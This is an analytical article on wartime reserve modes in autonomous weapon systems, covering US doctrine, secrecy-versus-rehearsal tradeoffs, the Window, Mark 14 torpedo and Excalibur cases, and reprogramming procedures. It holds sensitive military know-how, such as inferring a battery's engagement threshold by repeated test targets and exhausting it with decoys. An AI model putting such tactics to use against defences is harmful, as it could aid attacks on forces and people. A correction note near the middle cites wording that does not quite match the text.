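# Wartime reserve modes in autonomous weapon systems and how far they can be tested before war

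## What wartime reserve modes are and why they go unexercised

A wartime reserve mode (WARM, in US military usage) is a characteristic or operating procedure of a military system that its owner keeps unused until war or emergency, because it works best against an opponent who does not know of it. A radar may have a pulse pattern that it never transmits in peacetime. A missile may have a method of distinguishing aircraft from decoys that only a few engineers have seen working. The practice is part of electronic warfare, the use of electromagnetic energy to control the spectrum (radio, radar, infrared and so on) or to attack an enemy.

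Wartime reserve modes are harder to manage in autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, carry out functions such as selecting and engaging targets without further human action. If part of a system's behaviour stays switched off until a crisis, software and settings that have had little or no use begin controlling weapons when people have the least time to notice a mistake. A force faces the practical problem of how much it can learn about this behaviour beforehand without revealing it, and the problem lasts from the first choice of what to withhold to the order that switches it on.

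### The definition in US doctrine

*JP 3-13.1*, the electronic warfare manual that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2012 and have since replaced, gives a full public definition of wartime reserve modes. They are characteristics or procedures of systems used for sensing, communications, navigation, threat recognition, weapons and countermeasures. A reserve mode will add to military effectiveness as long as opposing commanders are unaware of it or misunderstand it, but they could exploit or neutralise it if they knew about it in advance. Forces deliberately hold these modes back for wartime use, and the modes are "seldom, if ever, applied or intercepted prior to such use".

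An opponent who knows that a mode exists may therefore still misjudge what it does and be surprised. The quoted phrase also joins two events that don't always happen together. A force applies a mode when it runs it, and an opponent intercepts the mode when his receivers pick it up. Engineers who run a withheld radar signal inside a shielded chamber have arguably applied it, but nobody outside can intercept it. The definition leaves open whether such a test counts as use.

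The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-85*, which replaced the older manual in 2020, has almost the same definition but leaves out the sentence about use before war. The omission changes little, since a mode that an enemy could neutralise if he knew of it still has to stay off the air. *JP 3-85* lists reserve modes under electromagnetic protection, which means keeping one's own equipment working despite jamming and interference. Yet the definition includes countermeasures, and both manuals class jammers and decoys as tools of electromagnetic attack. A reserve mode can therefore be a means of attack as well as protection.

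Most of the techniques behind such modes are public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff openly list radios that change frequency, radars that vary their pulse rate, protection for satellite navigation signals, and logic that lets an infrared missile keep tracking an aircraft that drops flares. Jamming techniques are public too. The *EW Glossary of Terms* (2026) from the Association of Old Crows, a professional body for electronic warfare, has an entry for digital radio frequency memory, which captures an incoming radar signal and sends back an altered copy so that false or misleading returns appear on the enemy's screen. A force can still hide the details of its own version, such as the exact pulse pattern, the order of the frequencies, or the test that separates a flare from an engine. The examples below illustrate such details, but none describes a known reserve mode.

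| Kind of system | Behaviour a force might withhold | What an opponent could do if he knew |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A radar pulse pattern never transmitted in peacetime | Teach his warning receivers to recognise it |
| Communications | A wider or differently ordered set of radio frequencies | Build a jammer that covers the added frequencies |
| Navigation aids | A backup signal, or a different way of processing satellite signals under jamming | Design interference for the backup as well |
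| Threat recognition | Signatures, or a rule for sorting signals, left out of peacetime files | Change the emissions that give his equipment away |
| Weapons | A missile's method of rejecting flares | Alter how his flares burn or when aircraft release them |
| Countermeasures | A particular false return from a digital radio frequency memory | Change his radar processing to discard it |

### Secrecy, rules and missing conditions

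Behaviour is unexercised when a force has rarely or never run it in the conditions and combinations in which it will be needed. Secrecy is the obvious cause, because opponents study each other's equipment in peacetime. In 2012 the Joint Chiefs of Staff described electronic reconnaissance, which covers finding, identifying and evaluating foreign emissions. In electronic probing, one side also sends signals into a potential enemy's devices to learn how they work. If an air-defence crew answers a probing flight with its best anti-jamming routine, the other side can record that routine.

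Peacetime spectrum and safety rules would keep some behaviour switched off even if no opponent were listening. International treaties and national laws govern the use of the spectrum, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff remind commanders that each country has the sovereign right to decide who may transmit inside it. Mobile phone networks and other civilian users occupy the same or neighbouring bands. Strong transmitters can also exceed safe radiation levels near ammunition, people or fuel. Even if a jammer's full-power setting is described in an open manual, it might never be used near a town, in a busy harbour or beside loaded aircraft.

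Other behaviour goes unexercised because the conditions for it do not exist before a war. The 2020 manual distinguishes the electromagnetic environment, meaning the radiation present, from the wider operational environment, which also includes systems that may radiate but have not yet done so. An opponent's unused reserve modes belong only to the wider environment, and a test permit cannot make the opponent transmit them. The manual also warns that safety, interoperability and reliability problems become more likely when equipment meets an environment different from the one engineers designed and tested it for. This warning covers all equipment that depends on the spectrum and includes no failure rates, so it gives reason to expect more problems in wartime but cannot be used to estimate how many.

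The remedy depends on why a mode goes unexercised. Testing in a closed facility can keep the mode secret, and testing at a remote range can avoid many of the spectrum rules, but neither provides the signals that an enemy will send only in war.

A secret mode can be better exercised than a publicly known one, so secrecy alone is a poor guide to where problems are likely. Engineers may have run a missile's secret flare rejection thousands of times in simulation and know well how it behaves. A harbour-defence system may have an emergency setting that its maker describes in the sales brochure but that nobody has ever run with every sensor, launcher and data link active.

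### Where a withheld mode enters an autonomous system

A hypothetical air-defence battery that can fire on its own has a receiver that measures an incoming signal's frequency, pulse spacing and direction. Software compares these measurements with a threat library, the stored signatures the system uses to recognise emitters, weapons and platforms. The library is part of the mission data, the loadable files that specify what the system may meet and how it should respond. Replacing these files is called reprogramming, and specialists can do it without rewriting the program around them. The engagement logic, a set of rules or learned functions, then determines what counts as a target and whether to fire. It may combine the library match with the object's speed, its heading and any reply to a friend-or-foe query.

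A reserve mode can enter at any of these steps, and a change at one step can alter the result at another that has not been changed. For example, a radar measures distance by timing an echo, and if the next pulse leaves before the echo returns, the distance becomes ambiguous. The greatest unambiguous range is the speed of light divided by twice the pulse rate, which is 150 kilometres at 1,000 pulses a second and 50 kilometres at 3,000. If the peacetime mode uses the lower rate and the withheld mode the higher one, an aircraft 70 kilometres away would appear to be 20 kilometres away in the withheld mode unless further processing removed the ambiguity. Radar engineers have known how to do this for decades, usually by varying the pulse rate and comparing the results, but the withheld mode depends on that processing in a way the peacetime mode does not. If the processing failed, an unchanged engagement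 rule such as "treat fast objects inside 25 kilometres as urgent" could apply to a fast aircraft that was actually 70 kilometres away.

In a crewed aircraft the same error would reach a pilot, who might find it odd that a contact had jumped 50 kilometres and hold fire. An autonomous system would hold fire for that reason only if somebody had programmed a check for it. On the other hand, software given the same inputs and the same internal state will usually do in war what it did in the laboratory. People behave differently under fire from how they behave in a simulator, and a crew meeting an unfamiliar mode for the first time may misread a correct display. How well laboratory tests predict an autonomous system's behaviour in war therefore depends mainly on whether they used the right inputs, which is the hardest thing to establish before the war happens.

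### What the public record can support

The doctrine confirms that US forces keep reserve modes, including in threat recognition systems and weapons, the two kinds of system closest to a decision to fire. Neither version of the definition mentions autonomy. Because governments classify the modes, outsiders cannot say which autonomous systems have one, how many there are or how often anyone has run them. The phrase "seldom, if ever" is a general description of practice and is not based on a count.

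A claim that a particular drone or missile battery has a reserve mode is usually an inference. The system has a radar, a threat library and behaviour that software can change, and US doctrine has forces hold back the special behaviour of such equipment, so the system probably has a reserve mode. This reasoning seems sound for modern weapons in general, but it is weak evidence about any one weapon, and weaker still for other countries' weapons because the doctrine is American.

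The public evidence is also skewed. A mode becomes public after a force has used it, retired it or had it exposed by a spy, and the modes still in reserve may not resemble those. Comparable cases, such as software that failed on its first operational use, can show how unexercised behaviour goes wrong, but not how often reserve modes fail.

### Complexity, coupling and alert

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce serious accidents even when people build and run every part with care. He sorted systems by their interactive complexity and by how tightly they are coupled. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. Tight coupling means that one part's behaviour affects others quickly, leaving little slack or time to intervene. A dam is tightly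 coupled, but engineers can follow how its parts interact. A university has many unforeseen interactions, but also plenty of time to deal with them. A nuclear power station, in Perrow's account, is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures combine unexpectedly and their effects spread before anyone understands what is happening.

Devices that share the spectrum can affect each other without being deliberately linked. The Joint Chiefs of Staff attribute most system degradation to electromagnetic interference and list intermodulation among the unintentional causes. In intermodulation, two signals mix and produce others at new frequencies. For example, transmitters at 3,000 and 3,100 megahertz can produce unwanted signals at 2,900 and 3,200 (twice one frequency minus the other). If a reserve mode moves the second transmitter to 3,050, the unwanted signals move to 2,950 and 3,100. A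 planner who cleared the peacetime frequencies would have had no reason to check a receiver at 2,950 for interference.

A higher alert posture tightens the coupling, first by shortening the time for decisions. A missile that flies at 700 metres a second and comes into view at 28 kilometres arrives in 40 seconds. If an operator needs 15 seconds to identify it and a supervisor another 15 to confirm, 10 seconds remain for everything else. A commander who expects such an attack has good reason to drop the confirmation, or to let the system fire unless somebody objects, but each manual check removed is one less chance for a person to stop an error.

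More systems are also active in wartime. The 2020 manual describes US spectrum operations as shifting from coordinating access to seeking superiority as a crisis moves towards armed conflict. The number of pairs of systems that might disturb one another rises from 15 with six active systems to 190 with twenty. Disturbances are also harder to work around because there are fewer clear frequencies to switch to and fewer idle systems to take over.

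Alert also has effects in the opposite direction. It brings more people on watch, and a force trying to hide may order its transmitters silent, which reduces interference while they are silent. Perrow's pessimism also has critics. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied US aircraft carriers in the 1980s and found crews running a complex, tightly coupled operation with remarkably few serious accidents. Constant practice was a large part of their explanation, and a force that keeps a mode in reserve gives up some of that practice to preserve surprise.

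*Correction: in the second paragraph under "What the public record can support", the sentence beginning "As a statement about modern weapons in general" contains a drafting error. It should read: "As a statement about modern weapons in general this seems reasonable, but for any one weapon it is weak, and for the forces of other countries an American manual is weaker evidence still."*

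## Deciding what to withhold until war

Withholding a mode preserves surprise, but it usually leaves a force's own crews, engineers and commanders knowing less about how the mode behaves. How much a force gains and loses this way varies greatly between modes. Foil strips dropped to confuse radar need little rehearsal, while a torpedo with a new kind of detonator needs a lot. An enemy may take years to counter one secret and a few days to counter another. The public evidence on whether to withhold a mode comes from research on military secrecy in general and from older or simpler weapons.

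### When states conceal and when they reveal

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) contrasts weapons that still work after an enemy learns about them, such as a new tank, with clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once an enemy understands them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this ability secret. After a spy ring told the Soviet Union about it, the Soviet navy took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to regain part of the ability it had lost.

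Green and Long suggest that officials ask how unique a capability is and how easily the adversary could counter it. Their example of an obvious case for secrecy is CANOPY WING, an alleged US programme of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet command systems, known from East German intelligence sources. It had no substitute, and the weaknesses it exploited would have been fairly cheap for the Soviet Union to repair. At the other extreme, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence voice traffic. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

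Green and Long (2020) claim in *Conceal or Reveal?* that, in long peacetime rivalries, a state is more likely to signal a secret capability when the capability has a possible duplicate and when the adversary's ability to respond is in doubt. By this reasoning, most reserve modes should stay hidden. An opponent that has recorded a new radar pulse pattern may need only a new entry in its threat library to recognise it, and the owner may not have a second pattern ready.

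Thomas Mahnken, who heads a Washington defence research institute, wants the United States to reveal more. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, argues that a well-chosen revelation can deter a competitor or lead him to spend money on defences that do him little good. He would have officials consider:

- how much the competitor thinks the capability matters
- how the competitor's bureaucracy is likely to react
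- how fast he could counter it
- how much effort the counter would take
- how easily the owner could move on to something new

In *Selective Disclosure*, a shorter article drawn from that report, Mahnken (2021) notes that states have guarded electronic warfare and code-breaking techniques especially closely because opponents can counter them quickly. His case for disclosure is therefore weakest for the kind of behaviour that reserve modes contain. The last item on his list complicates this, because a force that can produce a new waveform every month loses little when an opponent records the current one.

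Keeping a capability secret also gives up its deterrent effect. Mahnken quotes George Keyworth, Ronald Reagan's science adviser: "There's no deterrence in a black program." This objection applies less to a reserve mode than to a secret aircraft. The opponent can already see the missile battery and knows it is dangerous, so hiding one of its modes removes only a small part of what might deter him.

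An opponent who sees a technique can also copy it. David Allison and Stephen Herzog responded to Green and Long in the same journal, in an exchange subtitled "Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks" (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020, *Correspondence*). Diffusion, the spread of a technology to other users, can matter more than countermeasures for a reserve mode. For instance, a force that depends heavily on radar may have more to lose from a jamming technique than the enemy it first uses the technique against.

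Uniqueness, ease of countering and the risk of copying help measure what a secret is worth, but not whether the hidden equipment will work. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, argues against Green and Long that a weapon its users never practise with in realistic conditions is likely to underperform and could fail completely. Mahnken gives the example of the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun that France developed in the 1860s in such secrecy that the army had little chance to work out how to use it. It had minimal effect on the Franco-Prussian War. Mahnken also observes that secrecy sometimes results from classification guidelines and purchasing procedures rather than a deliberate choice by officials. A wartime mode can therefore go unrehearsed even though nobody decided that the surprise justified the lack of practice.

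### Window over Hamburg

Window was the British code name for bundles of reflective strips that bombers dropped to confuse German radar. A strip about half as long as a radar's wavelength returns a strong echo, and a cloud of strips can fill a screen with false aircraft. The Royal Air Force had the technique for more than a year before using it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah*.

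Britain delayed using Window because it feared that Germany would copy it. Arthur Harris, who commanded the RAF's bombers, had urged its use for months. He recalled, in a passage reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*, that the Air Ministry agreed only when it could accept the risk of Germany using the strips against British defences. Germany already had its own version, Düppel, and had not used it either, according to *The Introduction of Window*, a page on the history of an RAF squadron. British secrecy therefore could not keep the idea from Germany, but first use would have shown the Germans that the technique worked on a large scale and removed any reason for them to hold back.

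RAF bombers first dropped Window on the night of 24–25 July 1943, over Hamburg. German controllers lost track of the raid and could not direct their night fighters. According to History Learning Site, a popular history website, the RAF lost 12 aircraft, or 1.5 per cent, when it could have expected to lose about 6 per cent. HistoryNet reports a planned force of 792 aircraft, which is consistent with the 1.5 per cent figure. On these figures, Window saved about 36 bombers that night, but the expected loss is an estimate, and losses varied considerably between raids.

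The advantage was gone by the end of August. *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, a chapter of the Canadian official history, gives the losses for the second and third of three raids on Berlin.

| Raid | Aircraft | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, expected without Window | 792 | about 6% |
| Hamburg, 24–25 July 1943, first use of Window | 792 | 1.5% |
| Berlin, 31 August | 622 | 7.6% |
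| Berlin, 3–4 September | 320 | 6.3% |

Berlin was farther away and more heavily defended, so the rows are not a clean before-and-after comparison. Nearly outdated aircraft also raised the figure for 31 August, when 17 of the 47 bombers lost were Stirlings. But the RAF sent only Lancasters and four Mosquitoes on the last raid and still lost 6.3 per cent. German defences had clearly recovered much of their effect within six weeks.

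They recovered largely by doing without the radar that Window had blinded. In the Wild Boar method, fighters gathered over the target city and looked for bombers against the light of the fires below. The Canadian history quotes a German radar operator who said that radar had nothing to do with his crew's success over Berlin that night. His crew had never tried the method before and disliked it. A week later German aircraft were also dropping bright parachute flares above the bombers. Window still had some value, because the bombers that suffered most on 31 August were stragglers outside its cover.

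Window is a favourable case for withholding because so little could go wrong with it. Harris recalled that his staff had already worked out how many strips to drop, how fast and over which areas. The strips had no moving parts or software, and crews only had to push bundles out at the right intervals. The RAF lost bombers during the long wait that Window might have saved, but the delay barely reduced the device's reliability on the first night.

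### The Mark 14 torpedo and its secret exploder

The US Navy entered the Second World War with a secret detonator, the Mark 6 exploder, in its Mark 14 torpedo. The exploder sensed the change in the magnetic field beneath a steel ship and fired the warhead under the keel, where one explosion could break the ship in two. It could also fire on contact with the hull. Work on it began in 1922 under extreme secrecy, and the first live test took place on 26 May 1926, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Staff fired two older torpedoes fitted with the new exploder at an obsolete submarine. One passed underneath without exploding, and the other broke the submarine in two.

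One success in two shots is almost no evidence about a weapon's reliability. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, it is compatible with any true success rate from about 1 to 99 per cent. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* attributes the two-shot procedure to the expense of destroying torpedoes and target vessels, and calls the first two years of the war the Mark 14's real test period.

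In peacetime practice, the Navy fired torpedoes with exercise heads in place of explosive warheads. The Naval Undersea Museum explains that the real warheads were heavier and made the torpedoes run deeper than their crews had set them. Practice shots therefore didn't show how deep an armed torpedo would run. The magnetic exploder had a similar problem, because the change it sensed in the magnetic field under a ship depended on latitude. It was first tested off Rhode Island, but much of the submarine war took place nearer the equator.

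In combat the torpedo had three faults that hid one another. It ran about ten feet too deep, its magnetic exploder often fired early, and its contact firing pin often failed when the torpedo struck a hull. The Naval Submarine League, a US submarine association, explains that failures of the magnetic exploder masked the other two faults. When a torpedo ran too deep to set off its magnetic exploder, the exploder appeared to have failed. When a torpedo passed under the hull or blew up on the way, its contact pin was never tested.

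If each of three faults ruins half of the shots that reach it, one shot in eight succeeds. Repairing one fault raises the rate to one in four, but a submarine captain with only a few torpedoes can hardly detect the improvement. He may conclude that the repair was useless and that the engineers were looking for the fault in the wrong place.

| Fault | How the fleet established it | Remedy | Time after US entry into the war |
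|---|---|---|---|
| Ran about 10 feet too deep | Fired torpedoes through a fishing net and measured the holes | Changed the depth calibration | Confirmed after almost 8 months |
| Magnetic exploder fired early or not at all | Collected repeated combat reports | Disconnected it | 18 months, and 27 months in the south-west Pacific |
| Contact pin jammed on square hits | Fired at cliffs and dropped dummy warheads onto steel | Modified the firing-pin mechanism | About 22 months |

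The fleet found the depth fault before the Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy's weapons office, accepted it. Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines based in Australia, ran the net test in June 1942 without the Bureau's approval. The Bureau disputed his method, and he repeated the test with the same result. The Bureau ran its own tests only after that, and they confirmed the fault on 1 August.

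Crews discovered the contact pin fault last because the first two faults had hidden it. The problem became hard to deny after the submarine *Tinosa* fired eight torpedoes at a stationary tanker from an ideal angle. Lockwood's staff then fitted exploders to ten dummy warheads and dropped them 90 feet onto a steel plate. Seven of the exploders failed. A square hit, which instructors had taught crews to aim for, bent the pin's guides, so the pin struck the primer too weakly to fire it.

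Secrecy only partly explains the Mark 14 torpedo's failures. The Naval Undersea Museum says that small budgets and a shortage of torpedoes prevented tests with live warheads. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, attributes much of the failure to peacetime economies, and some to excessive secrecy, poor communication between the torpedo station and the fleet, and the Bureau's reluctance to accept evidence of defects. The depth fault was unrelated to the secret exploder, and an older torpedo without that exploder also ran too deep. The Mark 14 is therefore better evidence of the effects of not exercising a weapon than of the effects of secrecy alone. Secrecy probably delayed the discovery of the faults, since fewer people understood the exploder well enough to question it.

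According to NavWeaps, many captains left port with the magnetic exploder active, as ordered, and switched it off once out of sight of land. Users of an autonomous weapon could disable a feature like this only if its designers had given them a way to turn it off.

### How quickly opponents adapt in Ukraine

The Japan Times (2024) reported that two confidential Ukrainian studies found that American guided weapons performed well at first but lost effectiveness as Russian forces adapted their jamming. Two artillery commanders said that the Ukrainian military had stopped using Excalibur, an American 155-millimetre artillery shell that steers by GPS signals.

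Kyiv Post, citing The New York Times, reports that the research covered nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells that Ukrainian crews fired on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. The reported hit rate fell from 55 per cent in January to 6 per cent in August, although the data for the later months were incomplete. TurDef's *U.S. Weapons Lose Effectiveness Against Russian Jamming* reports that the evaluation relied on direct visual observation of where shells landed.

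Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US research organisation, described a faster decline in a 2024 statement to Congress, quoted in the blog post *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system is only about 2* (Isegoria, 2024). He said that the hit rate started at 70 per cent and fell to 6 per cent after six weeks, and that a new weapon has only about two weeks at its best before countermeasures appear. His final hit rate matches the Ukrainian figure, but the Ukrainian decline took seven months. The Ukrainian numbers are the better guide because they come from a count of shells on named fronts over a stated period.

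Jamming may not explain the whole decline. The Washington Post, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal, reported that guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that do not use GPS, and that nobody was sure why. Russian units may have moved more often or hidden better. However, *Jamming JDAM*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes leaked US documents suggesting that Russian jamming was also making American guided bombs less accurate.

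Excalibur was not a reserve mode, because its use of GPS was publicly known. Russia also had GPS jammers before the war, so its forces had a head start that they would not have against an unknown technique. Germany knew the principle of Window before the Hamburg raid, and its defences recovered within weeks, largely by changing tactics. Neither case shows how long an unknown technique would stay effective, but planners who expect surprise to last through a long war would need a reason to think their mode is different.

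The Excalibur figures end in August 2023. By 2025 both armies were avoiding radio jamming by flying large numbers of attack drones that operators steer through a thin optical fibre. A withheld jamming technique may therefore lose its value without ever leaking, because the enemy has stopped using the signal it was meant to jam.

### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate the tradeoff between surprise and reliability. Suppose a working mode is worth 0.8 if the enemy doesn't know about it and 0.5 if he does. A known mode keeps some value, as Window did over Berlin. After open rehearsal, the mode works with probability 0.95. Let *p* be the probability that it works if the force keeps it secret and doesn't rehearse it.

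The rehearsed mode has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475, and the withheld mode has an expected value of 0.8*p*. Withholding is the better choice only if *p* exceeds 0.59. Secrecy looks attractive on this measure, since a mode could fail two times in five and still be worth withholding.

That result assumes that a failed mode merely does nothing. A failure in engagement logic can also hit friendly forces, as air-defence batteries have done in past wars. Suppose that the chance of this is 2 per cent for the unrehearsed mode and 0.2 per cent for the rehearsed one, and that such an event costs 10 on the same scale. The expected cost is then 0.2 for the unrehearsed mode and 0.02 for the rehearsed one. Withholding pays only if

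0.8*p* − 0.2 > 0.475 − 0.02,

which raises the threshold for *p* to 0.82. The added risk to friends costs 0.18, more than half of the 0.3 that surprise adds to the worth of a working mode. If the cost of hitting friends were above about 18, withholding would not pay even for a mode that was certain to work.

The example makes two other assumptions that favour secrecy. One is that the secret holds until war. Spies or careless transmissions might expose it, leaving the owner with a mode that is known to the enemy and unrehearsed. Suppose that the withheld mode works as reliably as the rehearsed one, with probability 0.95, but still carries its 2 per cent risk to friendly forces. Withholding is then the better choice only if the secret has at least a 63 per cent chance of holding.

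The example also covers only the first use. Suppose the war lasts ten weeks, surprise lasts two, and nobody repairs the mode's faults in that time. The average worth of the withheld mode falls from 0.8 to 0.56. Even without any risk to friendly forces, *p* must then exceed 0.85 instead of 0.59. Faults can go unrepaired for that long, since the Mark 14's lasted far longer than ten weeks. If engineers could find and fix faults in days, the threshold would come back down, so a force with fast repair has more reason to keep a mode secret.

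The historical cases can be placed only roughly on this scale. Window probably had a *p* close to 1. The Mark 6 exploder worked in three of the ten drops onto steel, so for square hits the *p* of its contact mechanism would have been well below even 0.59. The Navy did not know this in 1941. It had made the choice without an estimate of *p*, and the two shots of 1926 could not have provided one.

A force can rehearse in secret, as the US Air Force did with its first stealth aircraft, although the example treats secrecy and rehearsal as opposites. Every private test that finds a fault raises *p* without reducing the value of surprise, so the force can treat the threshold as a target for secret testing. Such testing cannot easily include practice alongside all the other forces that will be present in war, and many of the risks of friendly fire arise when these forces operate together.

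### Hiding the data while exercising the logic

A force might also withhold only part of the mode. It would keep the waveforms (the exact shape and timing of its signals) and mission data secret but exercise the engagement logic openly. In peacetime the system would run the same decision software as in war, but with ordinary signals and a peacetime threat library. In a crisis, specialists would load the withheld files.

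The literature offers some support for revealing a capability while hiding how it works. Holmes suggests that a navy could show that it can strike ships at a given distance while hiding the technical data on how it does so. Green and Long describe how the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft were effective while feeding it misleading information about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA had seen no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. However, both examples concern what an opponent believes, and neither addresses whether the owner's software has had enough practice.

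An autonomous weapon's engagement logic can be exercised in peacetime while its waveforms and data are withheld. This is attractive because mistakes in the logic would do the most harm: bad logic can make the weapon fire at the wrong target, whereas a bad waveform may make it miss. Opponents can also counter waveforms and data fastest once they have recorded them, so these parts benefit most from secrecy.

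But an opponent can defeat a system by exploiting its decision rules, without knowing any of its waveforms. Suppose a battery treats any fast object inside 25 kilometres as urgent. An opponent who learns this by watching exercises can send cheap decoys that meet the rule until the battery runs out of missiles, or fly his real weapons just below the speed that triggers the rule.

An opponent may learn a simple rule quickly. If he can fly test targets towards the battery and see how it responds, he can find a distance threshold somewhere between 10 and 50 kilometres to within one kilometre in six trials, by halving the remaining interval each time. Rules that combine speed, height, heading and radar signature are harder to work out. Four interacting features with 40 possible settings each give more than 2.5 million combinations, and an observer at an exercise sees only the few that the organisers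 chose. Exposure therefore matters most when the rule is simple and the opponent can choose the test targets.

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist, argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and this is now a standard principle in cryptography. In an autonomous weapon, waveforms and threat libraries resemble the key and engagement logic resembles the method, but the principle doesn't fully carry over, because an enemy who knows how the weapon chooses targets may be able to avoid being chosen.

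Keeping the numbers in the rules secret would make the logic more like a cipher. The force could exercise a rule with a threshold of 25 kilometres and load a different threshold in war. This protects the number, but the force would not have practised with the wartime rule, and that practice was the justification for the scheme. Raising the threshold from 25 to 40 kilometres may bring in civilian air routes or friendly patrols that the exercised rule never covered.

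The same difficulty arises when logic tested in open exercises has to work with withheld signals. The exercises improve confidence in how the logic handles the inputs it received, but much less in how it will handle the inputs that withheld files will produce. In the earlier radar example, the withheld pulse rate could make a distant aircraft appear close. A thousand peacetime exercises of the 25-kilometre rule would not reveal this, because the peacetime radar would never give the rule that false range.

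The worked example can show how much exposure a force could tolerate. Suppose that the withheld signals and the engagement logic each work with probability 0.9 without rehearsal and fail independently. The mode then works with probability 0.81, just below the threshold of 0.82, so open rehearsal of everything is slightly better than full secrecy. Now suppose that the force withholds the signals but rehearses the logic, and that these exercises raise the logic's reliability to 0.97 and halve the risk to friends to 1 per cent. The mode then works with probability 0.87, and its expected value is about 0.60, compared with about 0.45 for either alternative. This divided approach stays ahead of open rehearsal until observers learn enough from the exercises to cut the mode's worth from 0.8 to about 0.64.

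That margin depends on the assumption of independence, which the radar example contradicts. If many failures arise from interactions between the signals and the logic, exercising the logic alone will raise reliability by less than calculated. A force could reduce this shortfall by running the exercised logic with the withheld signals in a closed facility, but that would require a larger secret test programme.

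The parts of the logic that stop a weapon from firing are the best candidates for open exercise, because opponents can assume that they exist and the force can keep identification codes and zone boundaries in the withheld data. These parts include checks for friendly identification, limits on where the weapon may shoot and the procedure for aborting an attack. Rules for telling a real target from a decoy are poor candidates, because a decoy maker needs that information. They are also slow to replace, since a new rule needs fresh testing, whereas specialists can replace a compromised waveform with another if they have prepared one.

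## Listing everything that changes in the war configuration

A force that withholds a waveform or a threat library until war still has to find out what else will change on the day it loads them. The war configuration is the full set of code paths, data files, permissions and settings, including network settings, in force once a system switches to wartime use. Much of it may be unrelated to the withheld items. Engineers who test only those items can miss that another office will lift a transmitter limit at the same time, or that a computer has never run for more than a day.

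An inventory with one line for each difference between peacetime and wartime operation would reveal such things. No armed force appears to have published one for a reserve mode. The method below draws on US Air Force rules for updating electronic warfare files, on civil aviation software practice and on two well-documented failures, neither of which involved a reserve mode.

### Building the inventory

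Engineers can begin by having a computer compare the program and files that the system uses in peacetime with those meant for war and list every item that differs. They then trace which functions read each item. This also identifies rules that are identical in both configurations but will receive different inputs in war, such as the earlier rule that treats fast objects inside 25 kilometres as urgent. For a learned function, the item to list is the file of trained values, although nobody can tell its effects by reading it.

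Comparing files can't reveal changes in conditions that aren't in any file, such as how long the system has been switched on, how many objects it is tracking and what the commander has permitted. Peacetime logs help identify changes in the first two. If the longest run on record is 14 hours and the war plan calls for the battery to operate for a week, the difference goes on the list.

The entries below are for an invented air-defence battery.

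| Item | Peacetime | War | Owner | Latest evidence that it has run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code path | Range correction for fast pulses off | On | Software support centre | Laboratory run, current version |
| Numerical setting | Urgent inside 25 km | Urgent inside 40 km | Programme office | Simulation only |
| Mission data | Training threat library | Full library | Reprogramming centre | Laboratory run of the previous edition |
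| Network setting | Data link at 40% of capacity | 100% | Network manager | Nothing above 40% |
| Engagement permission | Operator approves each shot | System fires unless the operator objects | Commander | Simulator drill |
| Removed interlock | Transmitter shuts itself off if it may disturb civil aviation | Override | Spectrum and safety offices | None |
| Running time | Up to 14 hours | A week or more | Nobody yet | 14 hours |
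| Workload | 30 tracked objects | 400 | Test organisation | 150 simulated objects |

The owner is the person or office that can approve a change to the item and has to tell the others about it. Running time probably has no owner, because it depends on how crews use the equipment and no engineer sets it. Someone has to own it, if only to tell crews the longest run anyone has tested.

The last column needs more detail than a table can show, because "tested" alone is too vague to rely on. A useful entry gives the software version, the data file edition, the date, the test conditions and the other wartime items that were active. A laboratory run of the full threat library with every other setting at its peacetime value is evidence only about the library.

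### From a changed signal to a loaded file

Mission data may change many times during a war, so its entry in the inventory needs the most upkeep. The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021) sets out the US procedure for changing mission data. An earlier U.S. Air Force rulebook, *Air Force Instruction 10-703*, implemented parts of a 1990 Joint Chiefs policy on wartime reserve modes, which suggests that reserve modes and ordinary updates went through much the same system.

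Suppose that an enemy radar starts using a new pulse spacing. The cycle then runs as follows.

1. Analysts compare intercepted signals with the known limits for each emitter, by hand or with software, and flag the new spacing. A pilot who reports that his warning receiver behaved oddly can also start the cycle.
2. The reprogramming centre asks intelligence analysts whether the spacing is a real mode of the radar. It starts work without waiting for their answer.
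3. Engineers establish how the change affects each US system. They may recommend doing nothing, changing tactics, rewriting the mission data or the program, or altering or buying hardware. Units receive interim advice in the meantime.
4. The centre writes the new file and tests it in a laboratory by hardware-in-the-loop test, computer simulation or "critical analysis". Flight tests follow if the change requires them.
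5. The centre checks that the file works with the equipment that ground crews use to load and test the system.
6. The major command, a large Air Force organisation such as Air Combat Command, authorises the change, and the centre sends the file over a classified network. The authorisation is not an order to load it. The unit's commander makes the final decision.
7. Ground crews load the file, and the unit reports this within 72 hours of finishing.

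In combat the centre works around the clock and aims to release an emergency change within 24 hours of confirming that the system needs one. For an urgent change, typical of a crisis, the goal is 72 hours. Complex changes can take longer, and the goals do not show how long the work actually takes.

The three laboratory methods in step 4 provide different evidence. A hardware-in-the-loop test feeds simulated signals to real equipment and returns its responses to the simulation, so the new file runs on the machine that will use it. An analysis can be done without running the file. If an inventory records only that the file passed its laboratory test, readers cannot tell which kind of evidence supports the result.

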